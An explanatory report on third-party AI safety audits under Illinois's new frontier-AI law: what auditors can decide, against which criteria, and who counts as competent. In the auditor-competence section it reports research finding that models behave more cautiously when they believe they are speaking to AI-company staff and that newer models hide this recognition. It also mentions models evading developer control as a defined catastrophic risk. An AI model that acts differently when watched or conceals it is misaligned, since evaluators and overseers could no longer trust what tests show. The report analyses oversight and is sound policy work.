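# Private auditors and AI safety judgements: standards, accreditation and liability before certification exists

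## What an AI safety audit is and who now asks for one

In an AI safety audit, an outsider examines an AI developer and reports whether its systems, practices or claims meet stated criteria. A third-party auditor belongs to neither the audited company nor the government, and in practice is an accounting firm, a consultancy or a specialist non-profit. The audits that governments and companies now discuss concern severe risks, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Illinois will require these audits every year from 2028, the first American state to do so. There is no agreed standard for these audits, and no body accredits the auditors.

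TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the Illinois requirement while it was still a bill. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May 2026 that Illinois would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety compliance without established national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*).

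That sentence makes three claims, and some could be true without the others. The first is that there is no national standard for adequate safety practice and no certificate showing that an auditor can recognise it. The second is that auditors' determinations are subjective, meaning that competent auditors with the same evidence could disagree, for example about whether a safeguard is adequate. A good standard would reduce that disagreement, though probably not eliminate it. The third is that private firms make these determinations, not public officials. Some of what an auditor checks is hardly subjective, however, such as whether a company ran a test before a certain date, which is a matter of record.

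NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, made a stronger version of the complaint in written testimony six days later. It called the audit clause an impossible burden because no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods existed for frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose ones), while companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. It also objected to two vague terms, "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "meaningful human oversight". The operative sections of the final law do not use the first term, but they use the second without defining it.

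The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could already perform such audits. His reply answers the worry about who might do the work, but not the worry about standards. The legislators did not treat the lack of standards as a reason to delay audits. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with OpenAI and Anthropic in support.

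### Audit, evaluation, certification, accreditation, registration

People often use these terms interchangeably. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. An example helps to distinguish the terms. Suppose a developer publishes a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and states there that it tests each model for help with biological weapons before release. The example is realistic. According to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a non-profit that supported the Illinois bill, testified that three leading developers had reported, from their own tests, that their models could give meaningful assistance in building a biological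 weapon.

An evaluation tests a particular AI model. Evaluators give the model questions or scenarios and analyse how it responds. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra model before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got four and cut the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Even with more time, evaluations would have a more basic limit. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test.

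An auditor starts instead with the sentence in the framework. They would get a list of every model the developer released during the year, look for a test record for each, and check that the test came before the release and was of the kind the framework describes. If one release has no record, the developer's claim is false, and the auditor reports that, however harmless the model may be. A developer could also keep its promise exactly and still release a dangerous model. SecureBio's findings and the four days could both go into the auditor's file as evidence about one release. But the four days bear on a different question, whether the testing was good enough, and competent auditors may disagree about that. For example, they may disagree about whether a short test is enough for a model that differs little from a well-tested predecessor. Linero's words fit this kind of determination best,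 and it may be what she had in mind.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens the new auditors to financial accounting firms, which investigate and verify. The comparison fits the auditors' method better than their circumstances, because financial auditors belong to a long-established profession with detailed standards.

Certification would go further than an audit, because an outside body would formally state that the developer's testing, or the model, meets a standard. Customers could rely on that statement without reading the evidence. Certification requires a standard, which TechNet found missing, but an audit can use other criteria, including the developer's own published promises.

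Accreditation and registration apply to the auditor and provide no direct evidence about the developer. An authoritative body accredits an auditor by formally recognising that the auditor is competent for a defined task, such as judging a programme of biological-weapons tests. Registration is entry on an official list. Some lists require an examination, but others require only a form and a fee, so a registered auditor may know no biology.

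### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its audit duty on "large frontier developers". These companies train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training, and had, together with their affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The revenue threshold answers most of an objection raised in committee by Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups. He complained that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, but a company with that much revenue is unlikely to be without a lawyer.

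The law also addresses only a narrow set of risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, fraud by users or everyday errors.

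Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers must then publish transparency reports with new models, report critical safety incidents, respect whistleblower protections and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The duties to publish a framework and to retain an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that first crosses the thresholds after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The legislature set no deadline for the first audit report. Because the framework and audit duties start together, an auditor who begins work in January 2028 will have a year of transparency reports and public statements to examine, but hardly any record of how the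 developer follows its Illinois framework. The same companies will by then have had frameworks under California's law for two years, though.

Under the enrolled text, the version that both chambers passed, the audit must cover "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section requires a developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, review it every year, publish a transparency report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, and the protections for whistleblowers are in Section 20. The audit's scope in the statute is therefore narrower than the law firm Cooley and Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level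 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggest, since both describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The audit does cover incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

The words "comply with" mean that once the developer in the example publishes its promise to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, it has a legal duty to keep that promise. The auditor's job then includes checking whether it did.

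The auditor must work consistently with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase whose meaning for AI safety is open to dispute. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, points out that the Act sets no other qualifications and provides for no licence, certification, registry or disciplinary board. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the documents on its premises.

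After the audit, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. The report sets out any material deviations, the reasons for them and any recommendations. It must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real responsibility for them, and disclose the audit's methods, the nature of the information reviewed, the personnel and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report, "certifying the results". The word is unfortunate, because the lead auditor is vouching for the audit's results, not certifying the developer or its models in the sense explained above.

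The report goes to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer may make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions there too. The audit provisions give officials no express right to an unredacted copy, but legislators evidently expected them to hold one sometimes, because another clause exempts any unredacted copy held by the state from freedom-of-information requests.

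Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under the Act. An auditor who finds that the developer released three models without the promised tests cannot fine the company or stop a release, and the Act does not require the auditor to contact the Attorney General. The finding reaches the state in the redacted report. The Attorney General can then bring a civil action, in which the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The grounds include failing to have the audit, failing to follow one's own framework and making the false statements that Section 10 forbids. A bad report is not itself a ground, though the conduct it describes may be. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue under it, and its penalty section names developers but not auditors.

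### California, the White House and Paris

California will register AI auditors but does not require any developer to be audited. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, does require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described policy commitment rather than an audit mandate. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, does not require audits either. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the state first passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

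At the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It sets out four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces the wording. For the third layer, each company is to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Because the wording allows either an auditor or an evaluator, a company could keep its word without anyone issuing an audit conclusion. "As intended" most naturally means as the company intended, so the outsider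 would check whether biological-weapons tests, for example, work as the developer designed them, but would not have to assess whether the design is adequate.

Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reported that companies "should" adopt the controls under the document and that it carries no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Tribune's agency report therefore overstates the status of the four layers by presenting them as mandatory. But the document is more than advice, because its closing lines commit each signatory to the controls and audits. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* observes that companies remain free to choose their own auditor, who needs no government licence. It also mentions a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking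 such a public promise, though it is unclear whether the commission would.

On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This wording no longer offers an evaluator as an alternative, and it adds monitoring, which suggests continuing oversight. Minimum internal standards for the companies' controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled what the controls must achieve. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

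The Illinois Act lets a developer comply through a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only one with equivalent rules on incident reporting and independent audits. The September federal pledge has no incident-reporting provisions, so it does not appear to qualify.

Outside the United States, the usual request is for evaluation. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The developers themselves undertake only to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration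 does not use the word "audit". NPR reported in the autumn that the European Union's AI Act also recommends, but does not require, that large developers use third-party evaluators.

### What a first audit has to settle

Suppose that the developer in the example has its first Illinois audit in 2028. The questions will arrive in roughly this order.

1. What is the auditor to decide, and against which criteria? "Did every model have a test before release?" and "Were the tests adequate?" call for different work and can have different answers.
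2. Who is competent to decide it? The job needs someone who understands tests of biological capability and someone who knows how to audit, and few organisations have both.
3. Is that auditor independent enough, given that the developer chooses them and pays the bill?
4. What evidence can the auditor get, perhaps in a locked room and without taking notes, and how confident a conclusion will it bear?
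5. Where the conclusion rests on judgement, can another competent person follow the reasoning and see where it might have gone wrong?
6. If the auditor reports that the testing was sound, and it was not, who is liable for the harm?
7. Who decides which auditors may practise, inspects their work and removes the bad ones? The Illinois Act assigns this task to nobody.

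## Deciding what the auditor must determine and against which criteria

An auditor cannot answer the question "is this model safe?" as it stands, because it contains several questions that need different kinds of answer. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, illustrates this. It committed the company to a full assessment of any model notably more capable than the last one fully assessed, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. Among other things, testers had to determine whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They had to test a version without the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, since that training could hide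 what the model can do, and to allow for the resources of a realistic attacker.

### Four questions about one promise

The easiest thing to establish is whether Anthropic ran the test at all. The auditor has to look for dated test records, check the company's list of models against release announcements and computing records in case it is incomplete, and work out which models were due for a test. The auditor can check the six-month interval from the dates. Checking the fourfold increase requires someone who can redo the calculation, but two people using the same method should get the same number.

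The auditor can also use records to check, in part, whether Anthropic ran the test as it had promised. Logs show which version of the model the testers used and whether it still refused requests. But no log shows what resources a realistic attacker has, or whether such a person would pay for a month of expert help. The auditor needs a specialist to judge whether the testers' assumption about the attacker falls within the range that informed people would accept.

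Anthropic could also have fully kept the promise but run a poor test. A written virology exam, for instance, may measure what a model knows without showing whether a novice could use its advice in a laboratory. Whether a test is good enough depends on how well its results apply to real misuse, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and what a stronger test would have cost. Biologists and evaluation specialists can judge these factors, though they will sometimes disagree.

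Experts can try to estimate, roughly, the risk that remains after the tests and safeguards. How much of that risk people should bear in return for the model's benefits is a value choice, and the authority to make it lies with a legislature, a regulator or, where neither has acted, the developer's own management. Auditors don't have that authority. They can check that the executive named in the framework made the decision, had the test results at the time and applied the company's published threshold. But a finding that "the executive accepted the risk in accordance with the policy" is about procedure and doesn't mean that the risk is acceptable.

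### What makes criteria suitable

Accountants have rules about when they may give a conclusion on something other than past financial information. The main international standard is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). According to the Journal of Accountancy, it is the foundation for the main American attestation standards, issued by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Under ISAE 3000, an auditor must determine before accepting the work whether the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The AICPA instead lists relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness.

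Criteria are relevant if the audit result helps the report's readers decide something. A rule that every model must have a dated test record helps an Attorney General check whether the developer ran the tests, and rules about how to run them help establish whether it did what it promised. Neither kind of rule is much help to a member of the public who wants to know whether the model is dangerous. That reader needs criteria for the quality of the tests and for the remaining risk, which are the hardest to write.

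Criteria are complete if they include everything that could change those readers' decisions. Criteria for whether the test took place must cover models that the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases. Criteria for whether it went as promised must include every promised condition, such as the removal of safety training. Criteria for a good test would need to cover at least the choice of tasks, the testers' effort and the score that counts as a warning. Criteria for acceptable risk would have to include the model's benefits and who bears the harm, but there is no agreed list of what else they should include.

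TechNet's complaint about "highly subjective determinations" is strongest on reliability. Reliable criteria let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. A date easily meets this requirement. "The resources of a realistic attacker" meets it if someone specifies a budget, a number of hours and a level of skill. "An adequate test" does not if the criterion is only the word "adequate", but it comes closer once experts have broken it down into parts. "Acceptable risk" does not meet it until someone sets a threshold. The standard's explanatory material says that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. ISAE 3000 still requires auditors to use professional judgement, which it defines as applying training, knowledge and experience to make informed decisions within the professional standards.

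Neutral criteria do not favour a particular result. A developer could bias the answer to even the simplest question by calling a new model an update, so that no test is due. It could make its promises easy to keep by promising little, and it could bias a judgement of test quality by choosing tests that its models are known to pass. The problem is worst when the question is how much risk is acceptable, because the developer earns the revenue while strangers would suffer much of the harm.

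As for understandability, most readers can follow a test date, but they would need an explanation of effective compute or of why one biology test is better than another. A limit such as "less than one chance in ten thousand a year" is easy to understand, though it may be impossible to verify.

ISAE 3000 also requires the criteria to be available to the people who will use the report. This requirement is awkward to apply in Illinois, where the auditor sees the full framework but the public may get a redacted version. If a redacted passage contains the threshold for dangerous capability, the public can learn that the developer met the standard without being able to read it.

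An auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable must discuss this with the client. If the criteria can't be fixed, the auditor must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires the auditor to accept it. That exception would not apply under the Illinois Act, which requires developers to retain an auditor but doesn't require any firm to take the job. An auditor who discovers the problem after accepting must consider withdrawing, and one who continues must give a qualified or adverse conclusion or disclaim any conclusion. It is sensible to agree on narrower questions at the start. A firm could agree to determine whether the tests took place and met the promised conditions, and state that it will not conclude on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

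### Reporting findings without a conclusion

An auditor can also avoid giving a conclusion. The AICPA has long distinguished examinations and reviews, which both end in a conclusion, from reports on agreed-upon procedures, in which the auditor carries out a list of specified steps and reports the findings. An auditor might write, "We obtained the developer's list of twelve models. We found a test record dated before release for eleven. We found none for the twelfth." Thomson Reuters reports that, under a standard in force since July 2021, the auditor may help to develop the procedures, needs no prior claim from the company and may issue the report for general use.

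Competent auditors would find almost nothing to disagree about in such a report. But the reader has to decide what the missing record means, and the list of steps may have left out the one that mattered. If the testers used the wrong version of the model and nobody had agreed to check the version, the error will not appear in the report.

A report of this kind would probably not meet Illinois's requirements on its own, because the finding on substantial compliance and the assessment of internal controls both require a conclusion. But the method would suit the parts of the audit that concern dates, publications and filings.

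### The available criteria

The main criterion in Illinois is the developer's own frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, so outside standards can also become audit criteria through it.

A client can properly choose the criteria, and Linford & Co's *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement*, an audit firm's explanation of the American rules, treats this as the normal arrangement. But the client usually chooses from criteria that someone else wrote. The AICPA put its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), which companies use for reports on matters such as data security, out for public comment before issuing them. Criteria from a body that the AICPA's governing council has designated also count as suitable by definition. A developer's own framework has been through no public comment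 and doesn't come from a designated body, so the auditor has to test whether each promise in it is a suitable criterion.

Some promises in developers' frameworks will be too vague to audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes one from a published framework, "we may also solicit external expert input", and says that nobody can meaningfully audit it. A developer that consults nobody has not broken this promise. Replacing "may" with "will" would create a duty that the developer could breach, so developers that write their own criteria have a reason to draft them cautiously. Self-written criteria also make audit reports hard to compare, since a clean report may use the same words whether the framework is demanding or weak. The criteria can also change during the year. Illinois allows a developer to modify its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification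 within 30 days, so the auditor will have to check each release against the version in force on the release date.

Three outside documents could supply some of what is missing. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It lists outcomes for an organisation to work towards but expressly leaves the organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Outside bodies can certify a company against it, and another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers those bodies.

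The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to the subject. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories commit to evaluate these models, to set out in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have let some developers meet one of its duties by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article that provides for such codes.

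| Criteria | What an auditor could conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | The developer kept or broke its published promises | Whether the promises were demanding enough |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The developer's processes cover the listed outcomes, with any gaps | Whether a given test was good; how much risk to tolerate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system meets or fails stated requirements | Whether any particular model is dangerous |
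| EU code, safety and security chapter | The developer took the promised steps for its most capable models, including a reasoned decision on risk | Whether the limit that the developer set for itself is the right one |

All four leave the level of acceptable risk to the developer. The European code constrains that choice most, because the developer has to state its limit beforehand and defend it. The other two outside documents cover organisations more than models, which is a drawback for most purposes but useful for one part of the Illinois report. PCAOB's *AT Section 501*, an archived standard from the American regulator that oversees auditors of listed companies, allows an examination of internal controls only if management has evaluated them against suitable criteria. Illinois asks for a detailed assessment of internal controls but supplies no such criteria, which ISO/IEC 42001 could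 provide.

*AI assessments*, a paper by the accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, lists insufficiently defined criteria among the weaknesses of current AI assessments. It advises policymakers to define an assessment's purpose and, where possible, the recognised standards for it. EY sells assessments and would benefit from more demand, but the advice is sound. Illinois defined the purpose but not the standards.

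### How far compliance reaches into safety

Commentators disagree about how much judgement the Illinois audit involves. The NYU Stern Center calls it relatively modest because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. The law firm Akerman likewise described the bill as intentionally modest. But Cooley writes that AI audits require organisations to substantiate judgements about model safety and verify that risk measures work.

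The text mostly supports the modest reading. It requires a framework that describes how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, so the auditor checks that the review took place. Section 10 does not require the safeguards to be adequate. The auditor may still have to judge safety, however. If a developer promises "safeguards sufficient to prevent misuse by novices", the auditor must decide whether the safeguards were sufficient to determine whether the developer complied. Similarly, because false statements about catastrophic risk are banned, a developer that announces that its tests rule out meaningful help with weapons gives the auditor reason to assess the quality of those tests. Developers' own wording will therefore largely determine how difficult their audits are.

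### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

This phrase and "substantially complied" entered the bill together. The first Illinois General Assembly *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, called only for audits "consistent with best practices". The second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, called for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The next day, TechNet complained about the lack of standards. The Act defines neither phrase.

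In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is a technical term for the AICPA's standards on auditing financial statements. Under a strict reading, an auditor would have to apply rules about company accounts to records of biology tests. Many of those rules would not apply, and legislators are very unlikely to have intended this reading.

A looser reading, still within accounting, includes the AICPA's attestation standards, which cover other subjects and, according to the Journal of Accountancy, have a special section on compliance. Under this reading, the auditor would have to be a certified public accountant, so a specialist non-profit could contribute experts but could not sign the report. An Illinois developer would also have to formally assert that it had complied before the auditor could examine it. The AICPA does allow some examinations in which the auditor measures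 the subject directly, with no prior claim from the company, as CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA's New Direct Examination Engagements Standard Uses a Practitioner's Expertise* (2020) explains. But the Journal of Accountancy notes that this option is not available for subjects with their own special section. A materially false assertion about the developer's framework could itself violate Section 10.

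Alternatively, the phrase may have no technical meaning here and refer to what auditors in different fields commonly accept: planning, independence, sufficient evidence and a written record. Government auditors and auditors of management systems have their own published standards on these matters. This reading fits well with the words "consistent with", the addition of "best practices", and the view of Didech, the House sponsor, that small specialist firms could do the work. The drawback is that an auditor could choose the field with the most lenient standards. Readers could at least see which one, since the report must disclose its methodology.

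NetChoice adopted a fourth reading, on which the phrase means standards specific to the safety of frontier models. It argued that nobody can comply because no such standards exist. This reading confuses auditing standards, which govern how an auditor works, with the equivalent of accounting standards, which determine what the accounts should look like. The Illinois phrase concerns auditing standards, and there are several mature sets to borrow from. AI safety lacks a counterpart to accounting standards, so for now Section 10 and the developer's framework have to serve as one. Courts also tend to avoid readings that make a statute impossible to obey. The second and third readings both seem workable, and the NYU Stern Center suggests that the state's emergency management agency could issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

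### "Substantially complied"

The May amendments made the auditor's report less exacting. Under the earlier text, the auditor would have listed any instances of noncompliance it identified. Under the Act, the auditor describes whether the developer has "substantially complied" and reports "material deviations". This standard has three possible meanings, which could lead to different conclusions about the same developer, for example one that tested eleven of its twelve new models before release but missed the most capable.

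On a numerical reading, the developer substantially complied, because it did what it promised in 92% of cases. This reading is easy to apply, but it ignores which model the developer missed.

Lawyers often use "substantial compliance" for conduct that achieves a rule's purpose despite technical defects. The auditor would first have to identify that purpose, which is presumably to learn of dangerous capabilities before the public gets access. The developer fails because leaving its most capable model untested defeats that purpose. It would pass if it had tested all twelve models but filed one record under the wrong date.

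Accountants would think of materiality. Linford & Co's *SSAE-21* quotes the objective of an AICPA examination, which is to give an opinion on whether the subject matches the criteria "in all material respects". A departure is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the people who rely on the report. The auditor would have to decide who those people are, set a threshold in advance and consider whether small lapses add up. This reading fits the Act best, since the next clause uses the phrase "material deviations". It usually gives the same answer as the lawyers' reading, but twenty late filings, for example, might defeat no purpose individually and still give the Attorney General important information about how the company is run.

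A finding of substantial compliance would not protect the developer. The penalty section of the Illinois General Assembly's Act covers any failure by a large developer to comply with its own framework and omits the word "substantially", so the Attorney General could sue over a lapse the auditor considered too small to report.

### Is a 0.1% risk unreasonable?

Bos (2026), writing for NetChoice in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, argued that some of the bill's terms were too vague to audit. According to Bos, the bill prohibited deploying a model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk" without defining which risks were unreasonable: "Is a 0.1% chance reasonable? 0.01%?" Bos argued that the audit would be "theater" because an auditor cannot determine whether a company met an undefined standard.

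The bill before the committee contained no such prohibition. The phrase does not appear in the Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill as it left the Senate, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments that could have added it. Bos was probably thinking of a separate bill by Didech, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which uses the phrase three times. That bill also contains the words "severe emotional distress", about harm to children, which Bos also attacked and which do not appear in SB0315.

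The argument still needs an answer because legislators keep using the word. For example, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defended an earlier bill that would have prohibited using models in extreme cases involving "unreasonable risks" of mass casualties.

Courts have long applied "reasonable" to risks without attaching a percentage to it. Under a well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm, or B < P × L. For the Act's figure of $1 billion in property damage, the expected loss is $1 million at a probability of 0.1% and $100,000 at 0.01%. A precaution that costs $500,000 and removes the risk would be obligatory in the first case but not in the second. Whether either probability is reasonable therefore depends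 on what the developer could have done about the risk, and at what price. American law does not generally treat such terms as too vague to enforce. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal liability that depended on a question of degree, and Justice Holmes remarked that the law is full of such cases.

Financial auditors also apply terms that have no numerical threshold, such as "material". American auditors must consider whether there is "substantial doubt" that a company can stay in business. This requires them to judge the probability of a future event, but the standards give no percentage.

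These comparisons show that "unreasonable" can work as a legal rule, but they give less support for using it as an audit criterion. A court usually judges a harm that has already happened, and an auditor who doubts that a company will survive can learn from thousands of earlier bankruptcies. Nobody can yet measure whether a new model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe is 0.1% or 0.01%, so the P in Hand's formula is mostly guesswork. An auditor who reported that the risk was "not unreasonable" would be combining an unreliable estimate with a value judgement that nobody had authorised the auditor to make. Bos is right on this narrower point, so a public authority should set the threshold or list the required precautions, and auditors can then check compliance. The problem is not an argument against auditing the rest.

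Didech's separate bill dealt well with vague promises. It would have required the auditor to report any instance where the developer's plan was too unclear to determine whether the developer had complied, so vagueness would have counted against the developer. The Act has no such clause, though an auditor working under professional standards could get a similar result by qualifying the conclusion.

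One term that Bos criticized did survive. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes certain crimes and cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Bos asked whether a human must review every decision or every tenth. The phrase helps determine which incidents a framework must address, but the Act does not require developers to provide meaningful oversight or auditors to certify it. A model that attacks a power company overnight while nobody is watching is covered under any interpretation. The answer is less clear if one employee was skimming the logs of a thousand such systems, but a developer can avoid the problem by including that case in its framework.

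The word "reasonable" also remains in a clause that Bos did not mention. A false statement about catastrophic risk does not violate Section 10 if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". Here the open term protects the developer, and an auditor who finds a false statement will have to apply the term.

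## Choosing an auditor with the right competence

The first version of the Illinois audit clause set no test of the auditor's competence, so almost anyone could have been the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly received that version, an amendment, on 11 May 2026. Shaw Local reported that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, told a committee on 13 May that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job.

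The Illinois General Assembly amendment of 19 May added the requirement, now law, that auditors have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. According to CBS News, Didech relied partly on research by a working group of legislators in giving an assurance that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Both kinds of firm exist, but each tends to have only part of the competence the audit requires.

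### What counts as demonstrated competence

Curran's neighbour would probably fail the new test, but the clause is less strict than it looks. The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly uses the word "including" to introduce experience of hiring experts, so that experience is only one part of competence. A firm with good experts but no knowledge of auditing would therefore fall short. But a firm that once hired a specialist for two weeks has some experience of contracting with experts, and the Act doesn't say how many experts a firm must have hired, for how long or how recently. It also doesn't expressly require any of them to work on the audit.

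The expertise must also be in "the safety of frontier models", which may not include biology. An expert in how models deceive their testers may not know which step in making a pathogen most beginners fail at.

The Act also does not say to whom the auditor must demonstrate competence. In practice, the developer judges this first, when it chooses the firm. The Attorney General could later argue that an audit by an incompetent firm was not the audit the Act requires, and if that argument succeeded, the developer would face the penalty. A careful developer will therefore keep a record of why it thought the firm was competent.

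Allowing auditors to contract experts is sensible, and financial auditors routinely rely on outside actuaries and property valuers. ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard for audits of subjects other than financial statements, requires the person leading the work to understand the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion. It also requires the auditor to assess the expert's competence and the adequacy of the expert's work. The Illinois clause has no such rule, though "generally accepted auditing standards" may bring one in. Without such a rule, the neighbour could hire an eminent virologist and be unable to tell whether the virologist had answered the right question.

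### The parts of competence

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who audit or evaluate AI systems or work on standards and training. The interviewees broadly agreed on three areas of competence: technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management. They thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists.

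For audits of catastrophic risk, "technical knowledge" is too broad a category. A biologist who knows the risk domain can say whether a test covers the laboratory skills that a novice lacks, but designing model tests and interpreting their results is a different skill. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the identity they presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user was an employee of an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. A biologist reading the transcripts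 of such a test could easily miss that the model had changed its behaviour.

Audit method includes checking that a list is complete, choosing a sample, comparing what people say with the records, recognizing when there isn't enough evidence, and interviewing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside assessors find their blind spots.

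An auditor needs legal knowledge to decide which version of a framework applied on a given date, or whether a false statement was "reasonable under the circumstances". One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues wanted staff who could turn legal requirements into technical specifications.

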